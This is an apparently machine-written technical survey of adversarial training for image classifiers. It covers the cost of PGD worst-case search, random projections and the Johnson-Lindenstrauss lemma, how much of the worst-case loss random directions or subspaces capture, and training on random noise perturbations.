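# Random projections in place of worst-case attack search in robust training

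## Worst-case search, its cost, and what a random projection is

Adversarial training makes a neural network resist inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. For every training input, it searches for the small alteration that harms the network's performance most, then fits the network to the altered input instead of the original used in ordinary training. The search takes up most of the computing time, so researchers have tried to replace it with something faster. Some substitutes use random directions in the input space, random subspaces of it, or random matrices that compress a long list of numbers into a short one. The savings and drawbacks of such a method depend on what the search contributed to training.

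### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a hardly perceptible change to an image, found by maximising a network's prediction error, can make the network misclassify it. The best-known example is in Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and shifted every colour value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person cannot tell it from the original.

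Their explanation is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a model scores an input by a weighted sum of its $d$ coordinates, with weights of average size $a$. Shift each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the score moves by $\varepsilon a d$. No single coordinate has moved by more than $\varepsilon$, yet the total effect grows with $d$, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates. (Shifts with random signs would mostly cancel.)

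Researchers fix a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change they allow to an input, and a norm to measure it in. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a change is the largest shift of any one coordinate, and the $\ell_2$ norm is its Euclidean length. The inputs reachable within the budget form a ball around the original. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is $8/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so each of the 3,072 colour values may move by up to 8 on its scale of 0 to 255. The ball is a convention about what the attacker may do, and Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that it is not a complete theory of which images look alike. For example, moving a whole photograph one pixel to the left usually puts it far outside the ball, even though it looks the same to a viewer.

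### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of robust training as a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct label, both drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The network's weights are $\theta$, the perturbation is $\delta$, and the loss is $L$, a number that is large when the network's answer is bad. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the worst-case search for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is training. Removing the inner maximum and setting $\delta$ to zero gives ordinary training.

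The formula is attractive because a small enough value would guarantee a small loss for every perturbation in the ball. But the inner maximum is hard to compute. A network's loss has many separate peaks as a function of $\delta$, and nobody has a fast exact method for finding the highest one.

An approximation is easy, though. Write $g$ for the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the input. Over a short distance the loss behaves almost like a straight slope, $L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g^{\top}\delta$, and the largest value of that expression over the ball is

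$$L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|g\|_{*}$$

where $\|g\|_{*}$ is the sum of the absolute values of $g$'s entries if the budget uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and the Euclidean length of $g$ if it uses $\ell_2$. In the $\ell_\infty$ case the perturbation that reaches this value is $\varepsilon$ times the sign of each entry of $g$, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues turned the panda into a gibbon. How far the approximation holds depends on how sharply the loss bends inside the ball.

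### Projected gradient descent

The standard search takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient after each, so that it can follow the bends. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD (the name comes from minimisation, although the attack climbs). It starts from a random point $\delta_0$ in the ball and repeats

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)\big)$$

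where $g_t$ is the input gradient at the current point $x+\delta_t$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns the result to the ball if the step has left it.

If a colour value is 100 in the original image and the budget is 8, the attack can move it anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose the step size is 2 and the random start puts the value at 105. The gradient there is positive, so the first step raises it to 107. The second step would raise it to 109, but $\Pi_\varepsilon$ sets it back to 108. It stays at 108 until the gradient at that coordinate changes sign. The attack updates all 3,072 values by the same rule at once, and after $K$ steps the training algorithm updates the weights on $x+\delta_K$ instead of $x$.

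Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, they used 40 steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. To test whether the search came close to the true maximum, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different peaks of very similar height. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but conceded that the experiment could not rule out an isolated, much higher peak somewhere in the ball. PGD therefore aims for the worst case but returns only a lower bound on it, apparently a good one.

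### What the search costs

Computing $g_t$ takes a forward pass, which carries the input through the network to the loss, and a backward pass, which carries derivatives back to the input. An ordinary training step also takes one such pair, to get the derivatives for the weights. The unit of training compute here is one pair, so an ordinary step takes 1 unit. PGD adds one pair for every search step, so an adversarial training step with $K$ search steps takes about $K+1$ units, which is 8 for the CIFAR-10 recipe above and 41 for the MNIST one.

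Training time is roughly proportional to the count. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) reports 780 minutes to train a large CIFAR-10 network normally and 5,418 minutes to train the same network with 7-step PGD, a factor of 6.9 compared with the predicted 8. The paper puts the general slowdown at 3 to 30 times, depending on the number of steps. The ratio depends on $K$ rather than on hardware speed, so faster chips do not remove it. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs, the two groups cited in the paper had used 53 and 128 graphics processors for adversarial training.

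PGD is still the method that others measure themselves against. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, call it the de facto standard, and in their tests on CIFAR-10 with a mid-sized network it took 6,954 seconds, against 1,996 for training with a single gradient step. (The single step costs 2 by the count above, and has a failure mode of its own.)

The search steps also have to run one after another, which the count of passes doesn't show. As *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) points out, each step needs the perturbation that the previous one produced. Random directions don't depend on one another, so a computer can evaluate ten of them at the same time. The total work is still ten evaluations, but the waiting time may be much shorter.

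### Random projection from scratch

The vector $v=(3,1,2,1)$ has squared length $9+1+4+1=15$. Tossing a coin for each coordinate gives a row of random signs, say $(+,-,+,+)$, and adding up the coordinates with those signs gives $3-1+2+1=5$. A second row, $(+,+,-,+)$, gives $3+1-2+1=3$. The two rows reduce the four coordinates to two numbers, $(5,3)$. Their squares, 25 and 9, average 17, which is not far from 15.

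Those two rows were lucky, since other rows of signs can give a square as low as 1 or as high as 49. But the average over all sixteen possible rows is exactly 15, the vector's squared length, and the same method gives the squared length of any vector. Squaring a signed sum produces the square of every coordinate plus products of different coordinates, and these products cancel when averaged over all sign patterns. One row therefore gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate of squared length, and averaging over $m$ independent rows reduces the noise.

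A random projection is this operation in general: multiply a vector of length $d$ by a random matrix with $m$ rows, where $m$ is much smaller than $d$, and divide by $\sqrt{m}$ to keep lengths on the right scale. The entries may be random signs or draws from a bell curve; rows that are random perpendicular directions also work, with a different scaling factor. The central fact about it is the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984: for any $n$ points in $d$ dimensions and any distortion $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, there is a linear map $f$ into $m=O(\gamma^{-2}\log n)$ dimensions such that every pair of the points $u,v$ satisfies

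$$(1-\gamma)\,\|u-v\|_2^2\;\le\;\|f(u)-f(v)\|_2^2\;\le\;(1+\gamma)\,\|u-v\|_2^2,$$

and a suitably scaled random projection is such a map with high probability once $m$ is large enough.

The original dimension $d$ does not appear in the formula for $m$. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the bound with an explicit constant, $m\ge 4\ln n/(\gamma^2/2-\gamma^3/3)$. For 10,000 points and a distortion of 20%, this comes to 2,126 dimensions, whether the points have three thousand coordinates or three million. That is a huge reduction for large photographs, but less than a third for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. At 10% distortion the bound is 7,895 dimensions, more than the CIFAR-10 images have.

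Robust training often needs less than this. If the aim is to measure the length of one vector, such as the input gradient, $m$ does not depend on the number of points. Freksen (2021), in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, gives the single-vector version, in which $m$ grows with $\gamma^{-2}\log(1/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the acceptable probability of failure. He also shows that random projections roughly preserve the dot product of two vectors $u$ and $v$, with an error of at most $\gamma\|u\|_2\|v\|_2$.

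The matrix has to be independent of the vectors it projects, which matters a great deal when there is an attacker. Usually this is a convenience, since one can draw the matrix before the data exist, as Freksen notes. But the guarantee only covers vectors chosen without knowledge of the matrix. Anyone who knows the two rows of signs above can choose the vector $(0,1,1,0)$, whose squared length is 2 and whose projection is $(0,0)$. When the matrix has fewer rows than the vectors have coordinates, some nonzero vectors always project to zero.

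### Two meanings of "projection"

"Projection" has now appeared in two largely unrelated senses. In projected gradient descent, it means the return to the budget ball. This step is deterministic, leaves a point alone if it is already inside the ball, and gives a result with as many coordinates as its input. A random projection multiplies a vector by a random matrix and usually returns a much shorter vector. As *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) remarks, this is not strictly a projection. In linear algebra, the term means a map that changes nothing when applied a second time, and a matrix that turns four numbers into two cannot be applied to its own output. The loose usage has stuck, so "random projection" below always means multiplication by a random matrix, and PGD's projection step is called the return to the ball.

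### Three kinds of assurance

Papers in this field call a network "robust" on quite different grounds.

The most common measure of robustness is accuracy under known attacks. The experimenter runs PGD or a stronger suite, usually the fixed ensemble AutoAttack, on the test set and counts the inputs the network still classifies correctly. The result depends on the attack as well as the network. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% after a one-step attack, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. An attack may fail only because its search was weak. This matters most for defences that use randomness, since noise can make an attack fail without removing the weakness. A fair test of these defences is an adaptive attack, whose designer knows the defence in full, including how it uses randomness.

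A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction at a given input. Suppose the network's score for the correct class exceeds every other score by at least 1.2, and this lead provably shrinks by no more than 10 per unit of perturbation. Then no perturbation shorter than 0.12 can change the prediction, whatever method the attacker uses. Researchers usually report certified robust error, the share of test inputs that the network gets wrong or for which it has no certificate. Zhao stresses that a loose bound can fail to certify a safe input. The true worst-case accuracy therefore lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack, and for many networks the gap is wide.

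The last kind is a probabilistic statement about random perturbations, for instance that 99% of the perturbations from some distribution leave the prediction unchanged. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, places training for this goal between average-case and worst-case learning. The percentage can be estimated by drawing perturbations and counting those that leave the prediction unchanged. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) does this with 100 draws per image and rightly reports the result separately from accuracy under PGD, since the two can differ greatly. If none of 100 draws changes the prediction, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all draws would, but an attacker needs only one that does.

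A certificate can also be probabilistic, when its proof uses sampling. The claim still covers every perturbation in the ball, but there is a small, known probability that the sampling goes wrong.

### Where randomness can enter

Training on a randomly perturbed input gives the network a typical member of the ball to learn from. Using random projections to estimate a quantity like $\varepsilon\|g\|_{*}$ keeps the worst case as the target and makes only the measurement random. Substitutes of both sorts exist, and chance can enter at any of these places:

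- the perturbation, when training adds random noise to the input or confines the search to a few random directions;
- the sensitivity measure, when random projections estimate the size of the input gradient, or of the whole matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and training penalises the estimate;
- the data or the filters, when a random matrix compresses the images on their way into the network, or the filters inside it;
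- the certified bound, when random projections estimate the sums that a proof of robustness would otherwise compute in full;
- the prediction, when the finished network classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the majority answer.

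## How much of the worst case a random direction captures

Over a short distance, the worst perturbation within an $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|$, where $\|g\|$ is the Euclidean length of the input gradient. Computing $g$ takes a backward pass, while drawing a random direction takes almost no computation. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so a random step hardly changes the loss. When the loss is linear, simple geometry gives the size of this shortfall. Measurements on real networks are close to this prediction until the boundary between predicted classes starts to curve.

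### A single random direction

Let $u$ be a random direction of length 1. A step of length $\varepsilon$ along it changes the loss by

$$\varepsilon\,g^{\top}u=\varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $u$ and the gradient. The cosine, or alignment, is the share of the worst case that the step captures. To find its typical size, rotate the coordinates until $g$ lies along the first axis. The alignment is then simply the first coordinate of $u$. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and a random direction favours none of them, so each square averages $1/d$. A typical alignment is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$.

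For a CIFAR-10 image, with $d=3072$, the root-mean-square alignment between a random direction and the gradient is 0.018. The mean absolute alignment is $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}\approx 0.014$, an angle of 89.2 degrees. A random step therefore has, on average, about 1.4% of the effect of the worst one, and half the time it lowers the loss instead of raising it. One forward pass is enough to check this and flip the sign if needed. Averaging the squared slopes along random directions and multiplying by $d$ recovers $\|g\|^2$, but each direction on its own is a weak attack.

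For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the average share drops to 0.2%. Larger images also seem easier to attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that on one image collection, the mean squared change needed for misclassification fell from 0.00067 at a resolution of 64 to 0.000043 at 400. The paper does not establish whether high-dimensional geometry, the data or the networks are responsible.

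Under the $\ell_\infty$ budget usual for CIFAR-10, the natural random perturbation moves every colour value up or down by $\varepsilon$ with equal probability. The contributions from the gradient's entries then mostly cancel, and the loss changes by roughly $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. If the entries are all about the same size, this is again about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the worst case. If only one entry is nonzero, the random perturbation achieves the worst case half the time.

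Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, proved the general version for a linear classifier with weights $w$. Noise drawn evenly from an $\ell_p$ ball has to be larger than the worst-case perturbation by a factor of order

$$d^{1/p}\,\frac{\|w\|_{q}}{\|w\|_2},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

At $p=2$ this is $\sqrt{d}$ for any weights. For every other $p$ above 1 it is still of order $\sqrt{d}$ if $w$ points in a random direction. They then tested the prediction on VGG-19, a deep image classifier, with 200 ImageNet photographs, reusing a constant they had fitted on a linear classifier of handwritten digits. For every norm they tried, the prediction matched the noise level at which 1.5% of draws changed the network's classification.

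### Keeping the best of many

An obvious remedy is to draw many directions and keep the one that hurts most. It helps remarkably little. Alignments behave almost like draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the largest of $N$ such draws is on average no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}}.$$

For 1,000 draws on a CIFAR-10 image, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.067, and the true average is closer to 0.059. So a thousand forward passes capture about 6% of the worst case. A million draws would raise the bound only to 0.095, because it grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

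How many draws would it take to reach half the worst case? A theorem from Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, answers this, although they proved it for a slightly different purpose. They considered an input at distance $r$ from a flat decision boundary, the surface where the prediction changes, and drew random points from a ball of radius $R$ around the input. The probability that a point lands on the far side is at most

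$$\frac12\Big(1-\frac{r^2}{R^2}\Big)^{d/2}.$$

When the loss is linear, the perturbations that achieve at least half the maximum rise also lie beyond a flat surface, halfway from the center of the budget ball to its edge. Putting $r/R=1/2$ and $d=3072$ into the formula gives a probability below $10^{-192}$ per draw, which is too low for any amount of hardware to overcome. Reaching a tenth of the maximum rise is conceivable, but still takes about ten million draws for every image at every training step.

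### Combining directions instead

Keeping the best draw throws away what the others revealed. Suppose a method measures the slope of the loss along each of $m$ perpendicular random directions, which takes about one forward pass per direction. The steepest step available in their span moves along each direction in proportion to its slope, and it raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. Each squared slope averages $\|g\|^2/d$, so the step captures about

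$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}$$

of the worst case. This is a random projection applied to the gradient: $m$ perpendicular rows keep, on average, a fraction $m/d$ of a vector's squared length.

Combining random directions captures far more of the worst case than sampling the same number and keeping the best one. Ten combined directions do about as well as the best of a thousand, and combining a quarter as many directions as there are dimensions is enough to capture half the worst case.

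| Use of random directions on a 3,072-dimensional input | Forward passes | Share of $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$ |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, sign unknown | 0 | 0.014, up or down |
| Keep the best of 1,000 | 1,000 | about 0.06 |
| Keep the best of 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | at most about 0.095 |
| Combine 10 | 10 | about 0.06 |
| Combine 31 (1% of the dimensions) | 31 | 0.10 |
| Combine 768 (a quarter) | 768 | 0.50 |

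One forward and one backward pass give the whole gradient, so there is no reason to measure 768 slopes to get half of it if a backward pass is available. A random subspace is attractive only when $m$ is very small, the passes can run in parallel, or the method has no access to gradients.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, turned the same geometry into a theorem about distances. Let $r^*$ be the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and $r^*_{\mathcal S}$ the smallest one inside a random $m$-dimensional subspace $\mathcal S$. If the boundaries between classes are flat, then

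$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^*\|_2\;\le\;\|r^*_{\mathcal S}\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^*\|_2$$

with probability at least $1-2(C+1)\beta$, where $C$ is the number of classes and $\beta$ is a small number of one's choosing. The reason is that the direct route to the boundary keeps only $\sqrt{m/d}$ of its length when projected onto the subspace, so an attacker confined there has to walk $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as far.

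The two correction terms allow for an unusually lucky or unlucky subspace:

$$\zeta_1=\Big(1+2\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\beta)}{m}}+\tfrac{2\ln(1/\beta)}{m}\Big)^{-1},\qquad
\zeta_2=\Big(\max\big\{\tfrac1e\beta^{2/m},\;1-\sqrt{2(1-\beta^{2/m})}\big\}\Big)^{-1}.$$

Neither depends on $d$, and both approach 1 as $m$ grows. For ten classes and 95% confidence, $\beta$ has to be about 0.0023. With $m=250$, the required perturbation then lies between 0.86 and 1.20 times the $\sqrt{d/m}$ estimate. With a single random direction, it lies between 0.23 and 725 times the estimate. The upper end is so high because a single direction can run almost parallel to the boundary, and reaching the boundary then takes a very large perturbation. This almost never happens with a 250-dimensional subspace.

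Fawzi and colleagues emphasise the case $m=0.01d$, where an attacker who may use only 1% of the dimensions, chosen at random, needs a perturbation just ten times the minimum size. On many image tasks the minimum is so small that a perturbation ten times as large can still go unnoticed. They call such noise mostly random and only mildly adversarial, and conclude that a network vulnerable to worst-case perturbations is also vulnerable to this noise.

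They checked the law on four deep networks because such networks don't have flat boundaries: a small network, LeNet, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, and two larger ones, VGG-F and VGG-19, on ImageNet. For each network they took 1,000 images, drew a new random subspace for every image, and used an optimisation method to look for the smallest fooling change both inside the subspace and without restriction. They divided the ratio of the first change's size to the second's by $\sqrt{d/m}$, so a perfect prediction would score 1. When the subspace had a quarter of the dimensions, the average scores were 1.00 or 1.01. When it had a hundredth, they were 1.05 for LeNet on MNIST, 1.10 for LeNet on CIFAR-10, and 1.04 for both ImageNet networks. Scores for individual images varied more on MNIST (a standard deviation of 0.34) than on ImageNet (0.06 and 0.08), as one would expect when 1% of the dimensions means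 8 directions on MNIST and about 1,500 on ImageNet.

They also built a subspace out of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and scaled to many positions in the image, with $d/m$ about 228. A combination of these words too faint to see made the network classify the image as "pineapple". Such a subspace isn't uniformly random, so the theorem does not strictly cover it, but the law predicts about 15 times the minimum, which gives an idea of why this works.

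### Why the norm changes the exponent

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how many images an attack fools, which a ratio of distances doesn't directly give. The attack was PGD confined to a random subspace $V$ of the input space $\mathcal X$, and they tested it on a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. Each image got its own subspace, usually a random selection of individual colour values, and the attack took 16 steps inside it. They repeated this for 32 budgets and 32 subspace dimensions on the two smaller datasets, and for 8 of each on a sample of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They chose the step sizes carefully because, with some standard settings, the attack never reached the edge of its budget, which would have made small subspaces look safer than they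 are.

Plotting the success rate against the budget gives a different curve for each dimension. But the curves almost coincide when the horizontal axis is

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\dim V}{\dim\mathcal X}\right)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where $p$ is the norm of the budget. For an $\ell_2$ budget, $q=2$, and the square root of Fawzi and colleagues comes back. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, $q=1$, and the effective budget shrinks in direct proportion to the number of dimensions. An attacker with a quarter of the colour values has in effect half the $\ell_2$ budget, or a quarter of the $\ell_\infty$ budget.

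Removing coordinates can weaken an attack more under an $\ell_\infty$ budget than under an $\ell_2$ budget, because only the $\ell_2$ budget can be shifted to the coordinates that remain. Suppose the gradient is $g=(1,1,1,1)$. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1, the attacker can move every coordinate by 1, which raises the linearized loss by 4. With only one coordinate available, the rise is 1, a quarter of the original. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, the attacker can move all four coordinates by 0.5, for a rise of 2. With only one coordinate available, the attacker can move it by 1, for a rise of 1, which is half the original.

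In general, the worst case over a set of coordinates is $\varepsilon$ times the $\ell_q$ norm of the gradient's entries at those coordinates. A random set has, on average, a fraction $\dim V/\dim\mathcal X$ of the total sum of the entries' $q$-th powers, and taking the $q$-th root gives the exponent $1/q$. Godfrey and colleagues derive this for a linear classifier and take the close fit on deep networks as evidence that adversarial examples come from locally linear behaviour.

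The law fails for $\ell_1$ budgets. There $q$ is infinite and the exponent is zero, so the law predicts that the number of dimensions should not matter. But the best $\ell_1$ attack puts the whole budget on the largest entry of the gradient, which a small random selection will probably miss. The measured curves agreed when the subspace contained a large share of the dimensions and diverged when it was small. An alternative formula based on the expected largest entry overcorrected. Attack success also fell at the largest $\ell_1$ budgets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where it should only rise, so the attack itself may have been flawed.

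Success dropped noticeably only once the subspace had less than about 10% of the dimensions. If success depends on the single combined quantity above, this cutoff isn't universal, and where the drop appears depends on how large the budget was. An undefended network usually fails at a small fraction of the budgets in common use. A network that barely withstands the full attack should become markedly safer with a much milder restriction.

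The linear exponent for $\ell_\infty$ holds for subspaces that select individual colour values. Directions that mix all the values capture more of the worst case under that budget. If the gradient is spread evenly, changing one randomly chosen value by $\varepsilon$ captures about $1/d$ of the worst case, or 0.03% on CIFAR-10, while changing all of them by $\varepsilon$ with random signs captures about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 1.8%. Both are one-dimensional random subspaces. The choice makes no difference on average only for $\ell_2$ budgets, where every direction is alike. For those budgets, the team also tried uniformly random subspaces on MNIST and got similar curves.

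### Subspaces that are not random

All of this holds for subspaces chosen without looking at the network. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) bounds how well such a subspace aligns with the gradient. A random $m$-dimensional subspace keeps at least $\sqrt{m/d}-t$ of the gradient's direction with probability at least $1-2e^{-t^2d/2}$. A subspace with 1% of the dimensions of an ImageNet photograph therefore keeps at least 0.09 of the direction 99.9% of the time. This is often enough for an attack to succeed; the paper cites an earlier attack that changed as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates out of some 150,000 and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time.

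But an attacker can do much better by collecting gradients from many images and keeping the directions they have in common. If the $m$ leading directions account for a share $s$ of the variation among gradient directions, a typical gradient keeps about $\sqrt{s}$ of its length in their span, however large $d$ is. Dohmatob and colleagues computed gradients on 1,000 examples and perturbed every image in a separate test set along the leading direction. The share of images this fooled rose rapidly with the budget.

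*Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) had already proved that a single small perturbation can fool a classifier on many images if the directions perpendicular to its decision boundary near the data lie roughly in one low-dimensional subspace. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) applied the idea to black-box attacks, which can query a network but not compute its gradients. These attacks normally estimate a direction from random vectors, and confining the vectors to a well-chosen subspace makes the attacks more efficient. This is a problem for defenders, because training that searches a random $m$-dimensional subspace covers $\sqrt{m/d}$ of the gradient, while an attacker who chooses a subspace of the same dimension well may cover most of it.

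### When the boundary bends

The shortest path to the boundary within a random $m$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional input space runs mostly parallel to the boundary. If the direct distance is $r$, the path's length is about $r\sqrt{d/m}$, which is long enough that even slight curvature matters. A surface with radius of curvature $R$ departs from its tangent plane by about $s^2/(2R)$ after a sideways distance $s$. For this path, the departure is about $r^2d/(2Rm)$, which is small compared with $r$ only if $r/R$ is small compared with $m/d$.

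The condition that Fawzi and colleagues impose has exactly this form. They measure curvature by fitting balls: at each point of the boundary between two classes, take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side, and let $R$ be the smallest radius this gives anywhere, on either side. They then require

$$\frac{r}{R}\le\frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{m}{d}$$

for the boundary with every class close enough to matter. If it holds, the $\sqrt{d/m}$ law survives with slightly looser constants, 0.875 in front of the lower bound and 1.45 in front of the upper one, and with probability at least $1-4(C+2)\beta$.

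For $m=0.01d$, the radius $R$ must be at least 500 times the distance to the boundary, which may be realistic. The authors could not measure $R$ reliably in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary near randomly chosen images. The boundary looked almost straight except at junctions where the boundaries of different classes meet, and these junctions don't matter because the condition applies to each pair of classes separately. For one random direction on CIFAR-10, at the same $\beta$ of 0.0023, the radius would have to be about eight billion times the distance. The theorem is therefore of little use for a single direction through a real network, though it may still be useful for larger subspaces.

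The flat law fails under strong curvature, and how it fails depends on which way the boundary bends. Take an image at distance 1 from a spherical boundary of radius 50, in 3,072 dimensions. If the other class occupies the ball, the boundary curves away from the image, and a random subspace of fewer than about 120 dimensions will usually miss the ball, however large the attack budget. Dohmatob and colleagues also use a ball to show that a limit on the budget in one of their theorems cannot be dropped in general. If the image's own class fills the ball instead, the boundary curves towards the image on all sides, and a random direction reaches it after a distance of about 10, where the flat law predicts 55.

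Curvature of the loss produces a similar split. Adding the next term to the straight-slope approximation gives

$$L(x+\varepsilon u)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,g^{\top}u+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\,u^{\top}Hu,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. Averaged over random directions, $u^{\top}Hu$ equals the mean curvature over all $d$ dimensions. If the loss bends upwards equally in every direction, a random step picks up the whole effect. If all the bending is in one direction, a random step picks up $1/d$ of it on average, 0.03% for CIFAR-10, which is far worse than the 1.4% it captures of the slope. Random directions are at their weakest against a sharp rise confined to a few dimensions. A multi-step search can follow such a rise once its gradient starts to point that way.

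An experiment by Sutton and colleagues suggests some caution about assuming that real networks are flat over the distances random perturbations have to cover. They trained a small network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, found the smallest step along the gradient that changed each prediction, and then tried 2,000 random perturbations per image, up to a fixed multiple of that step's length. At twice the length, at least one of the 2,000 fooled the network on 0.17% of the vulnerable test images. This rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. For two ImageNet networks, perturbations of up to ten times the length succeeded on only 2.5% and 1.4% of the vulnerable images.

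Random noise is a poor substitute for the gradient here, but it succeeded far more often than it could have if the boundary were flat and at the measured distance. In that case, the paper's bound on success at ten times the length is about 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 images. Curvature is one possible explanation. Another is that the attack overestimated the true distance for some images because it tried only the gradient's direction, at 256 fixed lengths. The experiment cannot separate the two. Either way, the exponential formula is more useful for explaining why sampling fails than for predicting how often it will fail on a given network. The $\sqrt{d/m}$ law is better supported by measurements, at least down to 1% of the dimensions.

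## Training on random perturbations, alone and with one gradient step

The least compute-intensive replacement for the worst-case search is to train on randomly perturbed inputs. This takes no more passes than ordinary training, but it leaves a network almost as easy to attack as before. Random perturbations help much more when combined with a single gradient step. This training takes 2 units of compute, compared with 11 for 10-step PGD training, and the noise helps prevent a sudden collapse that single-step training is prone to.

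### Noise instead of a search

Noise training repeats three steps for every training input:

1. Draw a random vector with as many coordinates as the input.
2. Fit it to the budget. For an $\ell_2$ budget, rescale it to length $\varepsilon$. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, draw every coordinate evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, or clip the coordinates that fall outside.
3. Add the vector to the input, keep the label, and update the weights on the result.

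Over many steps, this minimises the average loss over the random perturbations. Averaging the second-order approximation of the loss, with $H$ again the matrix of second derivatives, over random directions $u$ of length 1 gives

$$\mathbb{E}_u\,L(x+\varepsilon u)\;\approx\;L(x)+\varepsilon\,g^{\top}\mathbb{E}[u]+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}[u^{\top}Hu]\;=\;L(x)+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2d}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

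The gradient term averages to zero because $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely, and the rise it gives in the loss along one cancels an equal fall along the other. The curvature term remains because it is the same for $u$ and $-u$. Its size depends on the mean curvature $\mathrm{tr}(H)/d$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $H$.

Adversarial training adds about $\varepsilon\|g\|$ to the loss instead. The two penalties differ in size as well as in kind, and a classifier with two classes shows by how much. Suppose its score gap, the score of the correct class minus that of the wrong one, changes by at most $D$ per unit of perturbation and does so linearly. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to the wrong class. With the usual logarithmic loss, $\|g\|=qD$ and $\mathrm{tr}(H)=q(1-q)D^2$. The noise penalty divided by the worst-case penalty is then

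$$\frac{\varepsilon^2q(1-q)D^2/(2d)}{\varepsilon qD}=\frac{(1-q)\,\varepsilon D}{2d}.$$

If the worst perturbation can shift the score gap by 10, enough to turn a near-certain prediction into a near-certain prediction of the opposite, the ratio on a CIFAR-10 image is at most $10/6144$, or 0.16%. Noise training pushes the weights in a helpful direction, but with about a six-hundredth of the force of training on the worst perturbation.

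The penalty grows with the square of the noise's length, but by the same formula, the noise would have to be about 25 times as long as the budget to match the worst-case penalty. For an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, with colour values between 0 and 1, that means a standard deviation of 0.22 for every colour value. The image would look visibly grainy, and the second-order approximation is no longer reliable that far from the original image.

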